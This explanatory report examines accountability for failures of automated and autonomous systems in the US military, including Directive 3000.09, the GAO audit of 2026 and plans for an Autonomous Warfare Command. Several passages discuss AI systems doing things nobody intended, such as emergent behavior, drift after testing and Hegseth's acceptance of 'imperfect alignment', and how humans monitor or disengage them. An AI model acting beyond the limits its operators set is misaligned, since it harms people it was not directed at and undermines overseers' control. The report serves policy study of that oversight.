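# Human-machine teaming in the US military: who answers when automated systems fail

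## Terms, the chain of command and what accountability consists of

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and machines that can act or advise on their own, so that each responds to the other. The machine may be a drone that flies beside a crewed fighter, a truck that steers itself, or a program that sorts radar tracks or orders spare parts. For more than a decade, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has planned to use such teams in combat, supply and maintenance. Its officials say that people remain answerable for what the machines do, but it is less settled what that requires of anyone after something goes wrong.

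In an invented example, a sergeant on the night shift at an air base watches a radar display. Software labels each radar track friendly, unknown or hostile, and it has just marked a fast, low track as an attack drone, fifteen seconds from the fuel tanks. The track has not answered the base's identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply. A gun is already aimed at it and will fire unless the sergeant presses a key. She cannot see the aircraft, and reaching her captain by telephone would take a minute. She lets the gun fire, and it shoots down a friendly aircraft with a broken radio.

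Several people made choices that the shot depended on, but none of them chose to shoot at that aircraft. The sergeant did not start the engagement, though she could have stopped it. The captain had put the gun into automatic mode that evening, and a headquarters had written the rule that let him do so. Years earlier, engineers had chosen the speed and height at which the software would mark a track as hostile, and an official had accepted their test results. The Pentagon calls such a shot an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

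### Teams, functions and loops

In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) list four elements of such a team: the humans, the machines, the interaction between them, and the interface, which is the displays and mechanisms they interact through. The sergeant's screen is therefore part of the team, and a fault in the screen is a fault in the team. They also urge the Pentagon to apply the term to software with no physical form as well as to robots, because the great majority of interactions between people and AI involve such software. This wider definition covers decision-support software, which sorts data and recommends actions, such as targets or repairs, for a person to approve. It also covers failures that, unlike a drone leaving its course, nobody sees happen. If a parts record is lost from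 a database, for example, nobody may notice until a mechanic needs the part.

US and British planners tend to divide work between people and machines according to what each does best. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode (2025) objects that this treats their strengths as fixed, when the division itself creates new weaknesses. If a machine does the searching and a person monitors it, for example, the person has to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happens, which people do badly.

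Autonomy describes particular functions rather than whole platforms. A fighter with a pilot aboard may carry a missile that steers itself, while a drone with nobody aboard may do only what a distant pilot commands. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, therefore covers autonomous functions in both crewed and remotely operated platforms. Even a weapon it classes as semi-autonomous may find, track and identify possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator has selected the targets. The American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject. The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to a self-driving cargo truck or a program that orders parts. Its definitions may change, since a presidential memorandum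 of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The operator's role is a separate matter. A person in the loop must start each action. A person on the loop watches while the machine acts and may stop it, which Bode describes as sometimes no more than a "time-restricted veto." If the operator freezes or looks away, the gun still fires when the operator is on the loop, but not when the operator is in it. Some weapons have both modes, so the same crew at the same console may be in the loop at one time and on it at another.

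Official statements use these phrases loosely. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read it, and their story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a contrast between present systems, in which a human initiates actions, and future ones, in which AI initiates them and humans monitor it. The Pentagon told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported another official's claim that Directive 3000.09 itself requires an operator in the loop. The directive sets a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and defines weapons that select and engage targets with no further input from an operator.

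A person in the loop does not necessarily check the machine's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine does not flag. It grows under pressure and stress, Bode notes, and a person who only approves the machine's output appears to be in control without having much control. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI and data strategy for the Army, points out in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point that distrust also causes problems, because a crew that distrusts its software leaves it unused. A commander may overrule the software and find that his own judgment led to deaths, or accept its output and find that the software was wrong. Hawkins suspects that inexperienced leaders will defer more readily than experienced ones. That is an informed guess, and the experiments on automation bias bear more directly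 on the Patriot missile crews of 2003.

### How authority reaches the operator

Authority to use force starts with the president as commander in chief. It passes through the secretary of defense to a combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyber operations. It then passes through subordinate commanders to a unit and the person at the console. Orders specify what each level must achieve. Rules of engagement specify when it may use force, against what, and whose permission it needs first. System settings come last, and include the mode, the sector of sky that a gun covers, and the speed above which a tracked object counts as hostile.

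The gun follows its settings and cannot, as the sergeant can, read an order or a rule of engagement and ask what it means. Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, argues in another Modern War Institute commentary that engineers should build a commander's authority into the machine as a condition on its actions, and not leave it as "an instruction in a policy the system cannot read." Whoever turns the rules of engagement into numerical settings therefore exercises part of the commander's authority, even if they don't hold the rank.

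A commander who delegates authority down the chain of command keeps the responsibility. Under Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the command is absolute, and delegating authority does not relieve the officer of it. Part of the reason is that commanders could otherwise escape blame for the most dangerous decisions by giving them to the most junior person available. The commander also still controls much of what the outcome depends on, such as who does the job, how well that person is trained, and what limits apply. The subordinate also becomes responsible for how she uses the authority, so delegation between people increases the number who must answer.

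Responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software, the Pentagon official told NOTUS. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates them to do so with appropriate care. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put a similar principle into law. Its draft of the 2027 defense bill would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

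The Pentagon applies the same rule to software development. Under an instruction in force since September 8, 2026, developers stay fully accountable for code they generate with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat the code as unverified, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. A programmer can spend an afternoon on that review, far longer than the sergeant's fifteen seconds.

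Oktenli's main concern is the shortage of time. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a machine that completes an action before its supervisor can intervene has in practice acted without authority, and the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision." He adds that a series of individually permissible steps can add up to a harm that checking each step separately would miss. He proposes a pause before any high-stakes action, after which the machine aborts unless it has authorization. At the air base, aborting could mean that fuel tanks burn. Oktenli would vary the human's role with the stakes, leaving low-risk and reversible actions to the machine.

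But his diagnosis goes too far in the air base case, because the captain did make a decision. Hours beforehand, he decided that the gun should fire at whatever met its criteria unless someone objected in time. He may not have known how often a friendly aircraft would meet those criteria. If so, his responsibility for the shot depends on whether he could have found out and whether the people who knew had told him. Bode describes models of human control that include even earlier stages, from the first research on a system through data preparation and testing, because people make choices at each stage that shape what the operator later sees.

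### The parts of accountability

A person is accountable for a decision if they must explain it and bear consequences for it. This differs from causing the harm. The sergeant's inaction let the gun fire, but others may be mostly at fault. Accountability consists of explanation, investigation, discipline or prosecution, compensation, and correction of the system. An institution can provide any one of these and withhold the rest.

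Explanation is an account of what happened and why, given by someone with the standing to give it. The people with a claim to hear it are the dead pilot's family, the pilot's service, Congress and the public. When software played a part in the event, the account depends on records of what the screen showed, which settings were active and which version of the program was running. The Department of Defense directive calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's coding rules also require software teams to record the AI models and versions they have used.

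An investigation finds the facts needed for an explanation, and it matters who runs it and why. The armed services keep safety investigations separate from the investigations that commanders use to decide on discipline. In safety investigations, they protect certain witness statements so that people will speak freely. As a result, victims' families may never read the frankest account of an accident.

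Discipline and prosecution require an individual at fault, and range from a reprimand or loss of command to a court-martial. Some philosophers and lawyers claim that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Compensation goes to those who were harmed and does not require finding someone at fault, since a government can pay a bereaved family without admitting fault. A supplier may also owe the government money or repairs under its contract.

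Correction changes the system, whether in its code, settings, training or rules of engagement, so that the same thing does not happen again. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense directive requires tests to have shown that programmers can rework it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive thus provides for explanation and correction, but it contains no procedure for investigating a particular harm, punishing anyone or paying anyone. Other laws and regulations cover those matters.

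Correction is often the easiest part of accountability for an institution to provide, because a software patch embarrasses fewer people than a court-martial. A service may instead punish the sergeant without changing the threshold, so the next sergeant faces the same screen and has the same fifteen seconds to respond.

### Kinds of failure

The Department of Defense directive defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming and decoys. The Pentagon aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," rather than to eliminate failure, which means that somebody accepts a risk on other people's behalf before anyone switches the weapon on. Any account of a failure should include that person's decision as well as the kind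 of failure it was.

In a malfunction, a machine does not work as designed because a part breaks or the code contains an error. For example, the brake on a self-driving supply truck might jam, causing the truck to roll into a barrier. Questions go first to the manufacturer and the mechanics.

A machine can also work as designed but meet conditions that nobody foresaw. Suppose engineers have tuned the same truck's obstacle detector on dry desert roads. On its first winter exercise, it registers blowing snow as a wall and stops in the middle of a highway. Investigators will find no broken part. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), engineers at the British consultancy Synoptix, treat this as a question of robustness in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. By robustness they mean whether performance declines gracefully near or just beyond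 the edge of the conditions the designers planned for. They concede that validating where that edge lies is still an open research problem. Accountability then depends on whether the testers should have considered snow and whether anyone told the unit that they hadn't.

A sound program can produce a bad result from wrong data. For example, if a clerk enters 200 flight hours for a helicopter blade that has flown 2,000, the maintenance software might recommend leaving the blade on. An enemy can also plant wrong data by faking a signal or setting out decoys. The software's output may look the same whether the wrong data came from a mistake by a clerk or contractor or from a hostile intelligence service.

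A poor interface or poor training can prevent an operator from using correct information from the machine in time. For example, a display might show unknown and hostile tracks in the same color, so that a new operator reads both as threats. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical air traffic control assistant whose recommendations take too long to understand. After enough of these, a controller may stop reading them, which the engineers class as disuse, or follow them without understanding them, which they class as misuse.

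Human misuse, more narrowly, is using a working machine against its instructions or outside its purpose, as when a driver tapes over a truck's dust sensor because it keeps slowing the convoy. The distinction between misuse and a poor interface matters a great deal to the operator, because misuse suggests a need for discipline rather than redesign. Larwood and colleagues' controller, who follows advice that nobody could have understood in the time available, could be classed as a case of either. If only one driver has taped over the sensor, the fault is probably his, but if every driver in the company has done it, an investigator should look at the sensor and at the commander who wanted the convoy to keep moving.

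### The questions for each case

Real incidents usually combine several of these failures, and the evidence about them is uneven. The cases that follow, from missile batteries to spare-parts software, therefore all face the same five questions:

1. What did people delegate to the machine?
2. What could the human know and do in the time available?
3. What failed?
4. Who investigated?
5. What followed for the people, the institution and the supplier?

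At the air base, people had delegated detection, classification, aiming and firing to an automated system. The sergeant knew only what one screen showed and had fifteen seconds to press one key. The aircraft's radio malfunctioned, and the classifier, working as designed, treated a silent friendly aircraft as an enemy. The sergeant's training may also never have covered a friendly aircraft that could not reply. Who investigates would depend on whether the services treat the loss as an accident, a possible offense or both. The consequences could stop at a reprimand for the sergeant, or they could extend to the captain who chose the mode, the official who accepted the test results and the company that supplied the software.

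## What Pentagon planners have said about machines and people since 2012

Since 2012, Pentagon planners have used advisory studies, speeches, strategies and memos to set out what work machines should do and who should watch them. Nearly all of these keep a person responsible for what the machine does, but that person's duties vary. The early studies also discuss at length how machines fail, while the 2026 plans mostly treat failure as acceptable if it allows greater speed.

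### Trust and brittle machines

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside scientists, engineers and former officials that advises the secretary of defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy. One reason was that commanders and operators did not trust the machines to work as intended in every situation. The board conceded that they had grounds for this, because many designs were brittle, meaning they performed badly outside the conditions their engineers had planned for.

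Much of the board's advice was for designers. Engineers at the time ranked machines by levels of autonomy, from remote control to full independence. The board told them to stop, because a drone's autonomy varies from one function to the next and may change when a search turns into a strike, so a single number for the whole drone is of little use to a designer. The board wanted designers to ask which functions to give the computer in each phase of a mission, and what everyone from the sensor operator to the commander needs to know about those functions.

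On this view, no machine is fully autonomous, because people supervise every machine at some level and choose the limits in its software. An investigator can therefore trace a failure back to human decisions, though the board did not settle whose decision should count most. The board asked for new ways to test autonomous systems and for training that would build operators' trust in them.

The board returned to the subject with greater urgency in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), recommending that the Pentagon adopt autonomy faster because opponents would adopt it too. The study distinguished autonomy in motion, meaning robots and vehicles, from autonomy at rest, meaning software that plans and advises. Its proposed projects included software to predict what supplies a force would need. A supply officer using such a program has hours to question a forecast, but may be unable to tell how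 the program reached it.

The 2016 study lists several obstacles to trust. A machine may sense and reason about the world differently from its human partner. The partner may be unable to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, redirect it, or audit its behavior afterwards. A system that learns may also behave differently months after passing its tests. The board gave reasons for both haste and hesitation, and later planners have tended to emphasize one or the other.

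### The Third Offset and the services' plans

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, built a strategy around these ideas. He called it the Third Offset because the United States had twice before used technology to offset an opponent's numbers, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By then China and Russia had their own guided weapons, and Work expected AI and autonomy to restore the American lead.

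In speeches in late 2015, he described two ways of pairing people with machines. In human-machine collaboration, the machine helps a person make a better decision, as when a fighter's computer merges data from many sensors into one picture for the pilot. In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed systems operate together, as when an Army helicopter crew directs a drone that scouts ahead.

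Work liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters. He took it as evidence that a person and a machine together could outdo either alone. The example suits a staff planning next week's convoys better than the sergeant at the air base, because chess players can see the whole board and have far more than fifteen seconds for a difficult move.

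Work also thought that authoritarian governments, which distrust their own people, would prefer full automation, whereas the United States would use machines to help people. At a Washington Post event in March 2016, he said the Pentagon would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, and would delegate only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. He talked most about the risk of losing a war or failing to deter one, and much less about who would answer for a machine's mistake.

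The armed services wrote their own plans. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, warned that as automation becomes more reliable, its human overseers become less likely to notice a critical problem and be able to take over, so fixing a machine's common faults can make the rare ones more dangerous. The study called for designs that keep the person informed and let the person and machine pass control back and forth.

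The Army's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2017) called for machines to scout, carry supplies and lighten soldiers' physical and mental loads. It said humans would stay in or on the loop, and it classed both as human control. The Navy published its *Unmanned Campaign Framework* in 2021. Representative Elaine Luria, a retired naval officer, complained that it was short on details.

### Principles, tenets and 64 tasks

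In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first, personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. Traceability requires them to have an adequate understanding of the technology and to be able to audit its data and design. Reliability requires each system to have defined uses and to be tested for those uses throughout its life.

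The principle of governability deals most directly with failure. It requires engineers to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to provide a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board's draft of the principles referred to "human or automated" disengagement. The final version omits those words, so it does not specify who or what should stop the machine. An off switch would have helped the sergeant only if she had recognized the error in time.

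In May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, issued a memo to put the principles into practice. Its six tenets covered governance, troops' trust in AI, the product's life from design to use, requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. In 2022 the Pentagon divided this work into 64 lines of effort in a plan called the Pathway. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026. According to the report, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance, and the services and defense agencies find the people and money to carry it out.

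Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction, though people building AI tools understood that they mattered (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). An official who ignores a tenet may therefore not have broken any rule that a disciplinary authority could enforce.

According to GAO, Hicks and her colleagues based the responsible AI Pathway on the premise that trustworthy systems would overcome users' hesitation and so speed up adoption. The Defense Science Board had reasoned in much the same way in 2012.

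### From Replicator to an "AI-first" force

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She called the machines attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Their low price makes it tolerable for a drone to crash in the sea with nobody hurt, but it does not address the danger of a drone hitting someone by mistake. For that danger Hicks pointed to existing policy, under which a human would always be responsible for the use of force. But one operator supervising a large group of drones cannot examine each one's choices as closely as the crew of a single drone can.

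When Replicator reached its deadline in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The program had cost about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In 2026 it asked Congress for $54 billion to fund Replicator's successor, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*.

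Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had by then changed the terms of the responsible AI program. In his January 2026 strategy memo, he called for an "AI-first" force across the department, with new deadlines and metrics for what AI adds to missions. He listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. GAO notes that the memo also specified that responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. AI companies set such policies as conditions for using their products. Without them, the law, the Pentagon's own policies and commanders set the limits.

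At SpaceX that month, Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment," KJZZ reports. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth was unusually direct about failure for a senior official, because he accepted in advance that some systems would do things nobody wanted. He did not say how much misbehavior would be too much, or who should decide.

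### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth then began changing who buys the machines. In mid-2026 the Pentagon created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to senior leaders rather than through a military service. The manager's office recommends how to divide money among the services and is designing a new purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. On September 30 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to establish a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. For now, the services do most of the purchasing.

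Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. An internal memo of November 30 gave the command's approved mission as leading the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." The mission statement, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, also mentions adaptation, combat power and "winning the cost exchange." It does not mention testing or the people who supervise the machines, but such statements are short and other policies cover both.

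The memo also required the team to send guidance to the forces by December 4 and consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month. It requires the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command to reach initial operational capability, when it can begin part of its work, by October 1, 2027.

Congress may not cooperate. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in its version of the annual defense bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). By early December, however, support for the command in that bill looked tenuous, to judge by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, which cites signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee.

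Funding was just as uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, explains that the start-up funds were to come from a separate reconciliation bill. The House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said that the $350 billion version of that bill "is not going to happen." Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* adds that he thought a bill with about $100 billion for defense had better prospects, and that he favored moving some items into the regular budget.

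Vincent writes that a new unified combatant command must be authorized by statute, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig cites section 161 of Title 10 of the US Code, under which the president may establish a command and notify Congress within 60 days. The law firm's reading is stronger because the section explicitly gives the president that power. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may still need legislation. Under the November memo's fallback, the secretary can delegate any authorities he already has.

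Mark Cancian of CSIS told Defense One that an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services would be a better model than a combatant command, which normally operates forces, according to The Daily Beast. He thought it would be a very bad idea for the command to run every service's drone operations, because drones must work closely with the units around them. His objection also bears on who answers for a failure. If a distant command controlled a drone that struck an American platoon, the platoon's commander would have had little say in what the drone did. If the command only bought the drone, questions about its design would go to one headquarters and questions about its use to another, and each could blame the other.

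### The audit of October 2026

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the military services and several agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included tools for recognizing targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO described the projects as they stood in March 2026. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warned against generalizing from the ten projects to the rest.

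Most of the projects had taken at least first steps toward the six tenets. Nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. Other answers were less reassuring, as KJZZ reports:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said that requirements for their projects did not align with the tenets.
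- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first figure can mislead because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them, while the four that reported none may have simpler systems or may not have looked hard enough. The answer about requirements is more troubling because contractors build to requirements, the written statements of what a system must do, and testers check against them. If no requirement calls for a targeting program to record its recommendations, for example, the supplier may not be obliged to give the government that record when an investigator asks for it.

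Units need to monitor a system's output to correct its faults, or they will learn of a fault only when somebody gets hurt. However, Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have settled the question of monitoring yet. The officials were also describing their own projects, and GAO did not measure how often any system failed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post that draws on the full report, mentions an Air Force complaint that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. That lack of transparency would make it harder to divide fault between a service and its supplier.

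The survey is limited evidence about Hegseth's policy because officials answered it months before the January 2026 strategy, so the gaps in their projects developed under the earlier, more cautious guidance. GAO found more recently that the Responsible AI Division, the central office for this work, had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. In April, 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council through which the services and agencies share lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organizations said that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time.

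GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email, but its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Its chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither recommendation by October 22, and the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

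### Speed and oversight

The first argument for speed is that machines could replace people in dangerous work. In December 2015 Work said that in ten years a robot ought to be the first through a breach, the gap that engineers cut in an enemy's defenses under fire. Each year such a robot stays in testing, soldiers do the job. Their deaths appear in casualty lists but never in a report on the delayed robot, so officials can easily undercount the harm done by their caution. Rivals are also developing these weapons, and a force that waits may meet an opponent whose machines react faster than its own crews can. Hegseth adds that people learn by using the equipment. At an October panel he said he expected the new command to improve with each iteration.

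Those who want more oversight reply that a fast system is of little use if its operators do not know when it will fail. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. He said people need to understand a system's operating boundaries to exercise judgment over it, and that they learn those boundaries through development, testing and training. In September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies might be putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

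Neither side has published the figures that would settle the matter. There is no public estimate of how many deaths a given delay has caused, and the GAO survey recorded procedures rather than accidents. Hegseth said at SpaceX that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were holding the Pentagon back. The audit weakens this common complaint, because a division with three employees and a council that had stopped meeting are unlikely to have caused much of that delay. Some officials said they could have used the council's help.

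The two arguments also apply to different failures. If a scout drone loses its radio link and crashes every week, the unit will notice, and rapid use will lead to a repair sooner than another year on a test range. But a friendly aircraft with a broken radio may approach an air base only once in several years. The sergeant would learn nothing from months of successful use about what her gun will do that night, so testers have to stage the event before the gun goes into service. The case for speed is strong for cheap drones over empty ground and much weaker for weapons that fire near friendly aircraft or civilians. The January strategy calls for every part of the department to move faster, and the separate treatment of weapons comes mainly from Directive 3000.09.

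## Directive 3000.09 and the dispute over who sets limits on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in January 2023 in the same post. It governs how the services design and test these weapons and whose approval they need. The Congressional Research Service points out that it does not prohibit them, contrary to many news reports. In 2026 a supplier, the president and members of Congress all tried to change the directive's limits or add their own.

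### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. These include operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

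Under Directive 3000.09, a type of target does not count as a specific group. An officer who sends a munition to destroy any tank of a certain model has therefore left the selection to the machine, while an officer who sends it against the tank column on the north road has selected a specific group.

The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire.

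### Judgment, tests and screens

Designers must meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the text does not define "appropriate." A US government paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why people use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The captain at the air base could therefore have exercised that judgment when he chose automatic mode, hours before the sergeant saw the track.

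Other duties are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for emergent behavior, which nobody designed or expected. After the first operational tests, they must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for new tests.

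The screen and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. They must show the system's status, make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had the training to use their judgment. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, so the sergeant's fifteen seconds would not by themselves break any rule.

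### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

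In the first review, reviewers examine the weapon's design and plans. They must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures unlikely. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they need evidence from tests and training, a finished legal review, and a system for noticing later changes in data or use that could cause failures. The weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially.

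Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

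These weapons must still go through testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require officials to document why the exemption applies. If there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing or its requirement for legal reviews by the services.

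Hicks kept Carter's standard of human judgment and his two-stage approval. Her version uses "operator" where his used "human operator," but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. She moved the military's part in the approvals from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the vice chairman, created a working group to advise the reviewers, and tied the use of AI in weapons to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. She also added the exemption for weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which will cover more weapons as the services buy more drones and robot boats.

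### Four weapons under the rules

Suppose a helicopter gunner picks out one tank on his screen and fires a missile that steers itself there. Because he selected the target, Directive 3000.09 classes the missile as semi-autonomous and does not require senior review, even if the missile locks on only after launch. In that case, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the chosen tank is the only thing in view when the seeker switches on. If the missile hits a bus that has pulled up beside the tank, an investigator would look at the gunner's choice and the procedures he followed.

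A warship's automatic gun has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. It is autonomous but operator-supervised, like the automatic modes of Patriot batteries and Aegis warships. It is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against equipment rather than people. The exemption covers only that use, and combatant commanders must ensure that nobody employs or modifies such a weapon for another purpose without specific approval. A captain would need that approval to turn the gun on soldiers ashore.

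A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. If an operator tells it to search a ten-mile square for any enemy radar, and it attacks without further approval, it is autonomous and no exemption applies. An American version would have to pass both reviews, and the reviewers would want to know whether it stays inside its square and what it does when it finds an airport's radar. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes the Israeli Harpy, which could hunt radars this way from the early 1990s.

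A drone capable of full autonomy can avoid the senior reviews if the Pentagon intends to use it only in semi-autonomous mode. Just Security notes that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still decides whether to engage. Only procedure and settings keep such a drone semi-autonomous, and a service can change those more easily than an airframe. Changing them to allow full autonomy would require a senior review, but the review would happen only if someone recognized that the change needed one.

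In the fourth case, a program in a command post ranks buildings as possible targets, and an officer approves each one before an aircraft strikes it with a guided bomb. The Pentagon's Maven software is this kind of program. The directive covers the bomb, but it is unclear whether it covers the program. The directive lists cuing and prioritizing targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, yet excludes any system that is not a weapon system. If the program does not count as a weapon system, the directive's rules on testing, screens and training do not apply to it, but the ethical principles still do.

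### What the directive leaves open

An approved autonomous weapon and the exempt ship's gun may both fire without a human in the loop. But requiring a person to approve the fire would not guarantee human control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation in time.

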